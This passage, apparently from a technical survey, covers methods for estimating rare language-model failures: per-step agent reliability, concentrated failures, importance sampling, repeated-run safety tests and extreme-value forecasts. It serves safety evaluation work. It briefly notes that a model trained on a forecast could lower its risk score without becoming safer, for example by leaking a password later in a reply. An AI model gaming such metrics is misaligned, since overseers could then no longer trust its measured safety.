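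Real agents follow the formula only roughly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested it on 23,392 runs with ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long. The model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to correlation between errors at different steps. But positive correlation by itself would raise the chance of a perfect run, because the errors would fall in fewer runs. A likelier explanation is that each step is less reliable in a long task. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is less than the formula suggests, since 76.3% to the fourth power is 34%. (Averaging the ten separate predictions would give a somewhat higher figure.)

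*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success declined roughly geometrically, with the risk of failure per step rising during the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law, because runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that is 98% reliable per step and repairs half its errors does as well as one that is 99% reliable and repairs none. A developer who needs the failure rate for 50-step tasks should therefore measure it on tasks of that length.

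### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each fail once in 10,000 answers. The first has the same chance of failing on every prompt. The second fails 10% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others.

| | Even failures | Concentrated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability on the worst prompt | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chance of any failure in 1,000 random prompts, one run each | 9.5% | 9.5% |
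| Chance of any failure in 1,000 random prompts, 100 runs each | over 99.99% | 63% |
| Typical result if the 100-run test finds failures | about ten prompts with one failure each | one prompt with about ten failures |
| Failures when a million users each repeat one random prompt 100 times | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who see at least one of these failures | about 9,950 | about 1,000 |

Distinguishing the models requires running each prompt more than once. Even then, the test can't distinguish them if the sample includes none of the second model's bad prompts, which happens 37% of the time.

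Among users who see any failures, nearly all of the first model's users see just one, while the second model's users see about ten each. The second model may be easier to fix, since blocking a few prompts would remove all its failures. But an attacker who knew one of those prompts would need only about ten attempts to cause a failure, compared with 10,000 for the first model.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures on school mathematics were strongly concentrated. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by changing names and numbers. On one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. They counted a failure only if the model's most common answer over several runs was wrong, which filters out occasional slips and makes the remaining failures more concentrated.

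Concentration can reduce the number of runs needed to measure rare failures. A random sample needs about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate. Kim and colleagues used importance sampling, in which the tester favors prompts that are likely to fail and corrects for this by counting each failure on prompt *s* as *w*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) failures, where *q*(*s*) is the probability of choosing *s*. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs for the same precision. Using importance sampling, they also found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with over 99.9% accuracy.

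The method uses failures from its first rounds to determine which prompts to favour. It also keeps drawing some prompts from the original distribution, so the estimate remains unbiased, but it has no advantage for kinds of failure that don't appear in those rounds.

### Running the same prompts many times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared results from three runs and 100 runs of each of the same 90 risky prompts. With three runs per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect. With 100 runs per prompt, the failure rates implied about 7,800 failures per 100,000 queries for GPT-OSS-20B and about 19,500 for Gemma 3N E4B.

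Extra runs cannot explain this contrast, because they make an average more precise without changing its expected value. The quick test used a different scoring rule, which gave half a point when the model neither clearly refused nor gave harmful help. But applying that rule to Gemma's results from the deeper test gives about 0.88, still well below 0.978, so the two tests probably differed in some other aspect of grading too.

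The definition of failure also changed the comparison between the models. Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted as failures, 11 times as often when unclear refusals counted too, and 2.5 times as often when gibberish was also added. The projected totals apply only to queries with the same mix as the 90 prompts.

Repeated runs are useful mainly because they measure *p*(*s*) for each prompt, which the developer needs to estimate the worst case or the share of prompts where *p*(*s*) exceeds a threshold.

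### Extrapolating from the highest test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the failure probabilities of single queries to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. A developer who knew *Q*(1,000,000) would know roughly what to expect from the worst query in a million. The method estimates it in three steps:

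1. Measure *p* for each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line becomes straight far enough into the tail.

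On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the failure probability by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.2%, one in 100,000 has at least 1.7%, and one in a million has at least 6.5%. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly show no failures.

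The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test. If the first figure had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for one query in a million would be 0.9% instead of 6.5%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. In most of these experiments, they counted producing a particular sentence or keyword as a failure, because they could compute its probability directly from the model without sampling thousands of answers. The table gives the average error in factors of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

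| Forecast | Test queries | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 100–1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 100–1,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When the test had 900 queries and the deployment had 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

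The errors were much smaller in a more realistic experiment, which sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. For up to 10,000 queries, the estimate for the worst query was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query had a failure probability above 50% but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, although a model's choices there may differ from what it would do as an agent.

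All these experiments assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they leave out the shifts between testing and use described earlier, as well as attackers who adapt to the model. The deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The method gives no margin of error, and none of its measures accounts for severity.

### Measuring very rare answers

Estimating a failure probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes a large number of answers, and the forecast needs such probabilities for many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number by applying importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They change the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from this altered model. They then weight each harmful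 answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues also show how much a single answer can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once at temperature 0. When it answered each 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Some of these may be grading errors, since a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

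Another model then wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, which gave 7,725 prompts. The rewordings were not designed as attacks, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from 0.02% to 45%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the worst wording of the same request.

Finally, they split the 7,725 prompts at random, using 30% as a test to predict the other 70%. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most *τ*, the predicted chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

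1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ

The predictions were close to the results, but the random split made the task easier. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request landed in the same 70% is about one in 7,500, so the test almost certainly included some wording of nearly every request. The result supports predictions for new wordings of known requests, but not for new kinds of request. The formula also gives a probability of zero to anything worse than the worst test prompt.

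*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an answer's severity passes a threshold, using only the model's answers. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 30% of those pass a third, the chance of passing the third is 0.3%. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that have produced the most severe answers so far, to find more like them.

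Eshra and colleagues applied the method to extremely long and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 runs, but their prompts are randomly generated strings of word fragments. They caution that the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate rates in real use.

### How far to trust forecasts of unseen failures

An independent test of the straight-line forecast had less encouraging results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and defined failure as beginning the reply with an offensive word. With only 44 test prompts, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, by median factors of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. With 5,000 test prompts and five other scores, such as answer length, the average forecast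 was too high for four of the five scores.

They identify several reasons for such errors. One is that the highest scores may depart from the line beyond the test data. The forecast is then too low if they rise faster than the line, and too high if they approach a ceiling.

The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the weaker attacks.

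A small change in use can have the same effect. Suppose two in every million real queries are of a new, dangerous kind that the test lacks. A million queries would then have an 86% chance of including at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that common measures of the overall difference between two distributions can be tiny in such a case, however much their worst cases differ. A developer therefore can't show that a forecast is safe just by showing that test prompts and real prompts are similar overall.

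Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. They warn that a model could lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a password later in its reply, so developers should also check it with measures that the training did not use.

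These results support forecasts for deployments 10 to 100 times the size of the test, if the test queries are a random sample of real use and the same weakness causes both the near-failures in the test and the failures in deployment. Even then, a developer should allow for an error of at least a factor of ten. If a dangerous kind of request is missing from the test and the model's answers to other requests give no sign of the problem, no curve fitted to the test results can predict the failures it causes.

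A developer with a large archive of conversations could test the method more severely. They could use 1,000 conversations from one month to forecast failures in a later month, and record the forecasts and their margins of error before measuring the outcomes. They could then repeat this after removing from the test every request that uses a particular tool. They could also train a copy of a model to fail at a known rate on a rare kind of request, and see how large a test has to be before the forecast accounts for those failures.

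Checking a forecast for one query in a million would take several million conversations, since three million would contain only about three queries that extreme. The developer would not have enough compute to run every query thousands of times. To reduce the compute needed, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst and using the remaining runs for the others.
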